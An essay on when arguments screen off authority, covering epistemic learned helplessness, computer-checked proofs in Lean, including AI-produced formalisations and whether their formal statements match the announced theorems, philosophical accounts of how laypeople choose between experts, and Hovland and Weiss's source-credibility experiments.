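An argument screens off its author when, once someone knows the argument, the author's identity gives them no further information about the claim. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night and a pavement that is slippery 90 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know that it is night.

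In this example, which uses invented numbers, an expert's opinion makes a difference only before the argument has been read. Suppose Arthur is undecided about a claim. He thinks that 80 per cent of true claims of this kind have a good argument behind them, compared with 20 per cent of false ones, and that experts believe 90 per cent of claims with a good argument and 10 per cent of those without. If he learns that an expert believes the claim, his probability rises from 0.5 to 0.74. Reading the argument then moves it to 0.80 if the argument is good or 0.20 if it is bad. If he reads the argument first, his probability moves straight to 0.80 or 0.20, and learning the expert's opinion afterwards doesn't change it.

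### Whether Yudkowsky assumes the asymmetry

An early commenter on the essay liked its conclusion but found nothing in it to support the asymmetry. He wrote that he could rearrange a few words and make an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence. He has a point, because the equation follows from the chain, and the chain is an assumption about how experts come to believe things.

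Sometimes an expert's belief comes before her argument. A dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and only afterwards list its features for a student. A student who already knows her diagnosis learns little about the patient from the list. More often, an expert bases her belief partly on evidence she never mentions. Another commenter observed that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. In those cases, the expert's opinion is still informative to someone who has read everything she wrote.

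The asymmetry is therefore strongest in fields where experts can write down all their reasons, such as mathematics, and weakest where they rely on trained perception. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who spent decades on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But because "algebra trumps authority", as he puts it, he also found a mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

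### Arguments that readers can check only in part

Few readers are in Arthur's position. A patient who reads a technical case for drug B might follow most of it but have to take two steps on trust, such as a statistical correction and a claim about how the liver breaks the drug down. Suppose that each of these steps is correct with probability 0.95 if an expert wrote it and 0.6 if a stranger did, and that errors in the two steps are independent. The author then still matters a great deal, because the same argument holds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, if it comes from the expert and 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, if it comes from the stranger.

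| Steps the reader cannot check | Argument stands, if by the expert | Argument stands, if by the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Yudkowsky's principle describes only the top row. Further down the table, even the expert can't be relied on to be right, because a long argument gives her many chances to make a mistake.

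A failed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the patient's belief in the claim varies less than the figures in the table. If drug B would have a 0.30 chance of being better even without a sound argument, and she leaves two steps unchecked, her belief that it is better is 0.93 when the argument comes from the expert and 0.55 when it comes from the stranger.

How much a reader learns from checking a step depends on how well she checks it. Suppose the patient examines both steps and never rejects a sound one, but notices only half of the errors. If she finds nothing wrong, the probability that both steps are sound rises from 0.36 to 0.56 for the stranger's argument and from 0.90 to 0.95 for the expert's, so she should still care who wrote the argument.

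Readers also can't check what an author has left out. Suppose a trial has an 80 per cent chance of a favourable result if a drug works and a 5 per cent chance if it does nothing. If a company ran one trial and it came out well, the likelihood ratio is 16. If the company ran twenty and published only one that came out well, the ratio is about 1.6, because a useless drug would produce at least one success in twenty trials 64 per cent of the time. A patient might read the same report in both cases and find every figure correct. She needs to know whether the company publishes its failures, which is a fact about the source.

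The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's own example of authority becoming irrelevant. David and Ernie both assure Arthur that they have given the best explanation they can, and Arthur can set their credentials aside only if he believes this testimony.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

The patient in these examples at least knows which steps she has not checked. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes a worse position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), in which a reader finds every step convincing but should not trust that impression. He used to read pseudohistory, and Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* seemed so obviously correct to him that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did, the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and then so did the replies to them, for several more rounds.

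He escaped by reading other cranks. One explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, while others traced it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. All of them seemed practically proven, but they could not all be right. This test is useful because it requires no knowledge of ancient history. If a reader finds four incompatible theories convincing, then his feeling of being convinced was wrong about at least three of them.

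Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology say and ignore arguments against them, even ones he cannot fault. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness, after the psychological term for giving up when repeated efforts make no difference. He applies it mainly to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knows little about, but he thinks many people should apply it more widely, because otherwise any smooth talker could persuade them of anything.

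He defends the policy on Bayesian grounds. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence. The policy also holds up under milder assumptions. Suppose a skilled advocate can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. A reader who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance before should now give it 11 per cent, however compelling she found the case. She would learn more if the advocate failed to convince her. That happens with 10 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, so it should halve her odds.

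Yudkowsky's equation applies to someone who knows how good an argument is, so none of this contradicts it. The reader Alexander describes knows only how good an argument seems, and a skilled advocate can make either side's argument seem good. Yudkowsky himself says that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone who cannot understand them.

The policy blocks true but unfamiliar ideas as effectively as false ones. A correct new theory from the same advocate would also move the reader only from 10 to 11 per cent. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people without the helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He was uneasy about *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, a book attacking mainstream advice on nutrition, because it made a strong case and he had no good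 way to tell whether it was another case like Velikovsky's.

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had given up too soon. One, writing as celandine13, said that judging strange claims is "not actually that hard". She isn't a biologist, but she can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, whether a theory needs five separate hypotheses to be true at once, and whether an author's arithmetic is right. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Chris Hallquist said that in disputes such as the one over creationism, it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that creationism is a special case because experts have rebutted it point by point, which historians rarely do for pseudohistory.

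I think the checks celandine13 describes are the best answer to Alexander, because they replace an impression with tests that false claims fail more often than true ones.

If 90 per cent of true claims pass a set of checks and only 30 per cent of false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 3, and passing raises a claim's probability from 10 per cent to 25. A reader can also have good reason to investigate a claim without believing it. An 11 per cent chance that an important new theory is right may be too low to justify belief but high enough to justify an afternoon reading its critics. This makes Alexander's refusal to be persuaded easier to defend than his refusal to listen.

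Another commenter advised testing arguments against reality. Alexander replied that the evidence usually leaves too much room for interpretation, though he agreed that cranks do worst on questions that anyone can easily test. Computers can now carry out this kind of test in mathematics.

### Computer-checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. According to lecture notes from MIT, users have to trust only its kernel, the part that does the checking. Everything that helped produce the proof, including code written by AI, counts as "untrusted search".

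This is the closest anyone has come to the situation Yudkowsky describes. Once the kernel has accepted the two steps the patient could not check, the expert's 0.95 and the stranger's 0.6 both rise to almost 1. The proof would be equally valid whether Barry, Charles or a swarm of software agents wrote it.

Mathematicians used to depend on one another's word more than outsiders might expect. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof took up about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker) uses its history to examine the roles of trust and consensus in the subject. Mathematicians can also doubt their own proofs. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, who spent much of 2019 obsessed with one of his own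 proofs and still had small doubts about it. In 2020 he challenged others to formalise it, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code. Most of the problems they found in the published arguments were minor, such as typing errors, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. So mathematicians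 who trusted the experts believed a true theorem, but they were mistaken in thinking that the published argument proved it.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means what its author says it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, but it accepts the statement as well-formed.

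A more troublesome mistake is a statement that is true, and therefore provable, but weaker than its author claims. In July, Washburn (2025) told the Lean community in *New Member* that he had proved a famous conjecture about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong nuclear force. He was new to the community and worked outside academia. He wrote that his 9,250 lines of code contained no gaps and rested on his own framework, Recognition Science. The final theorem states that there exists something that meets a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym". Lean attaches no meaning to that name, so a reader has to look up how Washburn defined the condition to find out whether the theorem is about Yang–Mills theory.

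Well-known organisations face the same question. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced several results by its models in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, including one on the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The physicist David Gross chaired a committee of five for the Yang–Mills result. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

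Douglas and colleagues had finished with the first submission by 25 November. In their statement that day, they write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, just as proving that an animal is a mammal does not prove that it is a whale. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. A reader who relied only on the computer's check would have been right that the proof was valid but could not have noticed the gap.

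Such checks can be laborious. Buzzard writes that the statement of the classification depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the most important ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is evidence because if a programmer had defined one of the groups on the list wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that accidentally let in extra groups would weaken the theorem and leave it provable, so a proof does not rule out every mistake.

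### What readers still take on trust

Most people who read that a proof was "checked in Lean" have to take someone's word for it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few readers could compile the proof themselves.

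They may also take the phrase to mean more than it does. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who checks only that a paper comes with Lean code is judging by a surface feature, like the Wikipedia reader who approved of an article because it had plenty of references.

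Jason Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, warns that many proofs by cranks and AI systems do not compile, and that there are questions about the axioms used in others, meaning the assumptions a proof may use without justification. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, deals with part of this problem. A sceptic writes down the statement she wants proved, which she must get right herself, and the axioms she will allow. The tool then checks someone else's proof against them. It can also run a second kernel, which is a sensible precaution because Lean has already had one bug that undermined its guarantee.

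Even with a valid proof of the right theorem, people may be unable to say why the theorem is true. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that Lean's experts are fully confident in the proof and describes explaining the argument as a separate challenge.

A kernel also cannot determine who deserves credit. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work it built on. In September 2026, mathematicians argued over OpenAI's Lean-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in particular over whether a researcher's private sessions with the company's software had shaped the proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who said that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". A proof is equally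 valid whoever found it, so checking its validity cannot reveal who did. People need drafts, dates and the testimony of those involved to settle that. Credit also affects how people judge later claims, because mathematicians earn their reputations partly through credit for past proofs, and most of what they tell other people has no computer-checked proof.

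## Choosing which expert to believe without being an expert

Few questions outside mathematics come with a proof that a computer can check. A patient whose two specialists disagree about drug B has to decide which one to believe, usually without being able to follow either one's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether she should try to follow it, and about what else she can base her decision on.

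### The case for deference

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs but not all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could not do the research, judge its quality or understand it. He does not count her reasons as evidence for the claim, since learning that an expert has made the claim does not strengthen the case for it. In Bayesian terms her reasons are evidence, because they raise the probability she assigns to the claim, though they would add nothing if she already had the expert's own reasons and could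 assess them fully.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections with an expert, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objections are any good. She may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. If she asks other experts to check the first one, she is still relying on experts.

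Experts rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 that involved charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. Preparing the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

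Hardwig allows that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert if she has reason to think he is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments directly. When even the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks she must suspend judgement or choose a side on an admittedly non-rational basis.

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three ways for an ordinary person to approach a public controversy. She can adopt the view of most experts, give up on finding the answer, or assess the arguments herself without giving weight to who endorses them. Huemer thinks the third is usually the worst. Someone whose eyes were accurate 60 per cent of the time would rely instead on an instrument that was accurate 80 per cent of the time. If the experts agree and she reaches the same conclusion,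 she has gained nothing from the work, and if she reaches a different one, she is probably wrong. If they disagree, then people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question, and she is unlikely to do better.

An obvious compromise is to use both the expert's judgement and her own. Suppose she initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5 and her errors are independent of the expert's. If she agrees with him, the probability that he is right rises to 0.86, and if she disagrees, it is still 0.73. She should side with him in both cases, and her own judgement should affect only how confident she is. If she backs herself whenever they disagree, her accuracy drops from 80 to 60 per cent. Huemer thinks the temptation to do this is dangerous enough to outweigh the small benefit of using both.

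He also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied the nature of morality carefully and come to accept non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral statements are neither true nor false. Few professors would adopt the view on the student's word. If his careful thinking is not good enough for them, it is unclear why they tell him to rely on it.

### The case for thinking a question through

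Huemer's comparison assumes that people know which instrument is accurate, but the patient with two specialists doesn't know which of them is more reliable. To defer well, she has to decide who counts as an expert, whether the question belongs to their field, and whether something other than the evidence explains what they believe. She cannot leave those decisions to experts without first choosing the experts, and sometimes the only way to discover that a field is unsound is to look at its arguments. Huemer accepts that a layperson may do better than biased experts, since intelligence can help people rationalise what they want to believe.

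In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi is more sceptical of experts. He cites evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that both groups have much the same cognitive biases. This is a good reason to be wary of expert forecasts, but not to doubt an electrician's advice about a fuse.

Deference also deprives other people of independent judgments. If every doctor adopted the majority view, the majority would know no more than the first few who formed it. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, distinguishes two aims. One is to believe what is most probably true given all one's evidence, including other people's opinions. The other is to base one's beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes them less likely to be true. A patient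 choosing a drug tonight needs the most probable answer, and a researcher can act on that answer too, but she helps her colleagues more by telling them what her own evidence suggests.

In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya replies to Huemer that critical thinking is valuable partly for forming a critical identity, not just for being right more often. That may be a good reason to teach it, but it gives the patient no reason to trust her own diagnosis. She would do better to use her critical thinking to judge the specialists.

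### What a novice can go on

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) updates this question by asking how a novice could be justified in trusting one of two rival experts more than the other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

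Much of an expert's argument consists of claims that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. When two experts also disagree about how well the evidence supports the conclusion, the novice is badly placed to judge that too. But she can watch them debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never answers his, this is some sign that the first expert knows more.

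Quick, smooth answers can easily mislead a novice, because a well-coached witness will give them too. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in courts where each side hires its own experts. A debate also favours the speaker whose claims are short. Saying that a drug damages the liver takes a few seconds, but explaining why the study behind the claim is worthless may take an hour.

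Goldman treats credentials such as degrees and licences as a form of agreement, because an institution awards them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers basic. Even a genuine credential, such as a diploma in astrology, is therefore only as reliable as the institution's own knowledge. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's argument that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite the profession's emphasis on credentials. Credentials also cannot help a patient choose between two equally qualified specialists. An institution's prestige can sway even the scientists who review papers for journals.

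If only one of two experts has a reason to lie, a novice should trust the other more. Interests can also distort sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that the companies distorted their findings, because they may have chosen to study the most promising drugs.

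Often both experts have something to gain, and an expert who stands to gain may still be right. Novices have the most trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares, because any expert in the field they ask for a second opinion will share it too. For example, researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers, because a question only experts can answer today may be one that anyone can answer later. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can likewise tell whether a repaired air conditioner works.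 When there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, she can place some trust in the people they train and recommend.

Luck is a better explanation for an expert's good record when there are few possible answers and many people guessing. If 1,000 forecasters toss coins to predict whether the stock market will rise or fall each year, about one of them will be right ten years in a row, and newspapers will interview that forecaster rather than the others. A doctor's successes also prove little if her patients would have recovered just as quickly without her. Novices often cannot get an expert's record at all. A juror, for example, has no opportunity to find out how often each expert witness has been right before.

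### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among experts can be the strongest evidence a novice has, but it adds nothing to the first expert's opinion if the others are only repeating it. Suppose the patient gives drug B a 20 per cent chance of being better than drug A, and five doctors then endorse drug B. Each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the doctors reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and her belief should rise to 98 per cent. If four of them are only repeating the first, the five endorsements together have a ratio of only 3, and her belief should rise to just 43 per cent.

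Goldman explains this with a formula for two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H. Writing X and Y for the fact that each of them believes it, their combined likelihood ratio is:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The second fraction measures how much Y's opinion adds to X's. If X is a guru and Y is a blind follower, Y will agree with X whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1 and Y adds nothing. The fraction is still 1 if Y agrees with X only 80 per cent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

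Y can meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by examining X's reasons and looking for objections X missed. Suppose four other doctors each review the first doctor's reasoning without consulting one another. Each endorses his conclusion 90 per cent of the time if drug B is better and 60 per cent of the time if it is not, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

| How the five doctors came to agree | Combined likelihood ratio | Patient's belief, starting from 20% |
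|---|---|---|
| All five judged independently | 243 | 98% |
| Four reviewed the first one's reasoning | 15 | 79% |
| Four repeated the first one's opinion | 3 | 43% |

If the doctors all rely on the same evidence, that also limits what their agreement can show. Suppose their only evidence is one trial, whose favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 16. The likelihood ratio of their agreement then can't exceed 16, no matter how many doctors there are or how carefully they read the trial.

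A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three doctors who investigated separately reject drug B, and twenty repeating the same lecturer favour it, the ratios are 27 against and 3 in favour. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, so he says that even if creationists were more numerous, a novice should not side with them for that reason.

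The patient may be unable to find out how twenty people came to agree. Even experts who have never met often learned from the same teachers, so Goldman rejects the suggestion that novices should assume that experts reached their views independently unless they have evidence otherwise. The patient also has to consider that some of the twenty may not exist, since one person can now use AI to run many accounts that express his opinion.

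### Whether to replace one's own reasons or weigh them

Once the patient has chosen an expert, she has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's other reasons rather than be added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that she based this view, called the preemption thesis, on Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz was mainly concerned with authorities that tell people what to do. For example, a driver who stops at a red light does not weigh the signal against his own view of whether the road is clear.

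A patient can replace her own reasons with an expert's opinion, or she can weigh the two together. Suppose the expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time, prefers drug B, while the patient, who is right 60 per cent of the time, has read the trials and prefers drug A. She should put the chance that drug B is better at 80 per cent if she replaces her reasons with his opinion, and at 73 per cent if she weighs the two.

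The right answer depends on whether she knows anything relevant that he does not. If he has read the same trials and already considered everything she noticed, his opinion screens off hers, and 80 per cent is correct. But if she remembers a severe rash from drug B that he doesn't know about, it would be foolish to ignore it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes a rule that covers both situations. Someone who completely defers to an adviser's judgement should believe what they expect the adviser would believe given their extra evidence, so in practice she should tell him about the rash.

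Jäger (2016) points out in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that preemption also has odd consequences when a layperson and an expert already agree. A student who has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it would have to give up her proof as a reason for believing it and rely on his word.

Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues against a general policy of either replacing one's own reasons with an authority's or adding the two together. She prefers to think of experts as advisers. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises the problem of experts who exploit the people relying on them. Suppose a financial adviser with an excellent record tells a client that the safest thing she can do is transfer all her savings to a company he owns. The client is alarmed, but if his opinion replaces her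 reasons, she seems to have nothing left with which to object.

Defenders of preemption can answer that it applies only to authorities, and that her alarm is a reason to stop treating him as one. *Preemptive Authority* argues that the view lets laypeople reject some outrageous expert judgements but not all of them, and that this is right because some outrageous judgements are true. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption and argues that accepting it does not leave people defenceless against predatory experts.

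With these concessions, the two sides nearly agree in practice. The patient should rarely trust her own reading of a trial over a specialist's, but she should still rely on what she knows about her medical history and the specialist's motives.

### Cognitive islands

A track record helps a novice only if she can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if outsiders can do this and subtle if they cannot. Anyone can test an expert axe-thrower by pointing to a target, and people can trust the licences of aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. Outsiders may still be able to connect a subtle field to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics for themselves, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work.

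A cognitive island is a field that is both subtle and isolated from obvious fields, so only people who already have some competence in it can recognise competence in others. Nguyen thinks morality and the arts are the most likely examples, and perhaps philosophy. Other fields come close. Elijah Millgram, whom Nguyen cites, suggests that outsiders failed to see the mortgage crash coming because high finance is so hard to check. A field can also become less subtle. Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, but a computer now can if someone has formalised the proof.

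Michael Cholbi argues that expert moral advice is useless, because the people who need it cannot tell who is qualified to give it. Nguyen replies that most people are partly competent. Someone who is generally perceptive but often misses when a joke is racially offensive can ask a friend whose judgement he has found sound on other moral questions. He can even recognise that a friend has better judgement than he does, if the friend keeps giving him arguments that make his earlier opinions look naive. This reply is less helpful to complete novices. If macroeconomics is a cognitive island, many voters have no good way to choose between economists.

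Partial competence also does not help people settle disputes. Conservatives and liberals who disagree about a moral question will choose different moral experts, so neither side will accept the other's. People with bad moral judgement will also choose bad advisers. A racist may choose a more fanatical racist as his moral guide, then treat their agreement as confirmation that he was right.

Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Ann and Ben came to trust different newspapers in much the same way, but they could compare the papers' election forecasts with the results, whereas on a cognitive island there are no results that both of them would recognise.

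One proposed remedy is to stop choosing whom to listen to and let everyone's opinion count. Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models, and it worked only if he assumed that more confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people already held most firmly.

### Whether laypeople can use these criteria

Even if Goldman's criteria work in principle, people must be able to apply them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether criteria of this kind reliably lead novices to a justified choice. Psychologists have tested the more modest question of whether laypeople notice the relevant facts about a source and distinguish between them.

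In *What Makes Sources Credible?*, Scharrer, Thomm and colleagues (2025) gave people without medical training pairs of documents that contradicted each other about a health issue. In one experiment, they varied one source's expertise and its pertinence, or how well that expertise fitted the question. In another, they varied the source's benevolence and scientific integrity. Participants considered all four qualities when judging the source and its claims, but did not clearly distinguish expertise from pertinence or benevolence from integrity.

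So laypeople consider both ability and motive, as Goldman's criteria require, but they blur related qualities together. This matters most when a source has one quality but lacks a related one. A distinguished heart surgeon who talks about vaccines has expertise but little pertinence, and people who confuse the two will give his opinion too much weight. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* similarly distinguishes identifying an expert from assessing whether a particular judgement of hers carries authority. A doctor who cares deeply about her patients may still be careless with data, so her kindness doesn't guarantee that her figures are accurate.

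Style can make expertise, integrity and benevolence even harder to tell apart. Rosman and Jonas describe an earlier study of theirs suggesting that laypeople rate an author more highly on all three when the author seems more scientific. A scientific manner may be weak evidence of training, but it gives almost no indication of whether someone means well.

Scharrer and colleagues controlled what participants learned about each source. Outside the laboratory, people have to find this out themselves, often from a video by someone they have never heard of. For *However I Judge it*, whose full title includes the words "I Think it's a Gut Feeling", Biermann and Taddicken (2026) interviewed people about real YouTube videos on COVID-19, some by experts and some by people posing as experts.

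## How people weigh the source and the message, at once and after weeks

People can explain in an interview why they trusted a video, but they may not know how much it changed their minds. To measure this, psychologists give different people the same message, attributed to different sources, and compare what they believe afterwards.

### The same articles under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles. The topics were whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would put cinemas out of business. Each article had two versions that drew opposite conclusions from essentially the same facts,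 and either version could end with the name of a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

Five days earlier, the students had filled in what looked like an ordinary opinion survey, in which 94 per cent called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent said the same of *Pravda*. Right after reading the booklet, they answered questions about the facts in the articles and gave their own opinions on the four topics. They did both again four weeks later, with no advance notice. Many students missed a class, so the main results come from the 61 who attended all three sessions and read a total of 244 articles.

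The students learned about as much from authors they distrusted as from authors they trusted. They answered 84.0 per cent of the factual questions correctly when the article had a trusted name on it, and 81.5 per cent when it had a distrusted one. But trusted authors changed the students' opinions much more. Hovland and Weiss calculated the net change, the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion minus the percentage in which a student moved away. It was 23.0 for trusted authors and 6.6 for distrusted ones.

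The names also affected how students judged the reasoning. Among those who had already agreed with an article's conclusion, 72 per cent thought the facts justified that conclusion when the article carried a trusted author's name, compared with 51 per cent when it carried a distrusted one's. Among the rest, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent. The facts were the same whichever author was named, so the students were partly judging the source when they thought they were judging the content.

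Four weeks later, the trusted authors' advantage had disappeared. The table gives the net change from the students' original opinions, in percentage points.

| Topic | Trusted author, at once | Distrusted author, at once | Trusted author, four weeks later | Distrusted author, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | 13.3 | 16.1 | 20.0 |
| Submarines | 36.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 |
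| Steel | 22.9 | −3.8 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Cinemas | 12.9 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| All four | 23.0 | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.0 |

The source's name made a large difference on the topics of submarines and steel, but no difference in the expected direction on the topic of cinemas. For cinemas, the trusted source was *Fortune* magazine and the distrusted one was a film gossip columnist. Students who thought little of the columnist may still have assumed that she knew about cinemas.

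After four weeks, some students had forgotten who wrote what, but most could still name the author when asked. Recall was lowest, at 55 per cent, among students who had disagreed with an article by someone they distrusted. To explain the four-week results, Hovland and Weiss therefore suggested that the students still knew who the authors were but had stopped using that information. A student asked about submarines might remember the argument without thinking of *Pravda*, even though she could have named *Pravda* if asked where she had read it.

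Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this idea in 1953 by reminding some participants, three weeks after a message, who had delivered it. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, express the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary. At first, the credible source was more persuasive than the non-credible one by 0.35 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the difference was only 0.02 among people who received no reminder but 0.75 among those who did. The reminded group had just 90 members, so chance may explain why their difference was larger than the initial one. Still, the result shows that doubts about a source can stop influencing people long before they lose the ability to recall them.

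### Two routes to an opinion

Hovland and Weiss showed that sources matter, but they did not show when sources matter most. Two theories from the 1980s address that question. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is about how carefully people think about the information relevant to an issue, which they call elaboration. People who are able and motivated to think take the central route and base their opinions mainly on the quality of the arguments. People who are tired, distracted, uninformed or indifferent take the peripheral route and rely on cues that are easy to use, such as the author's credentials or how many others agree.

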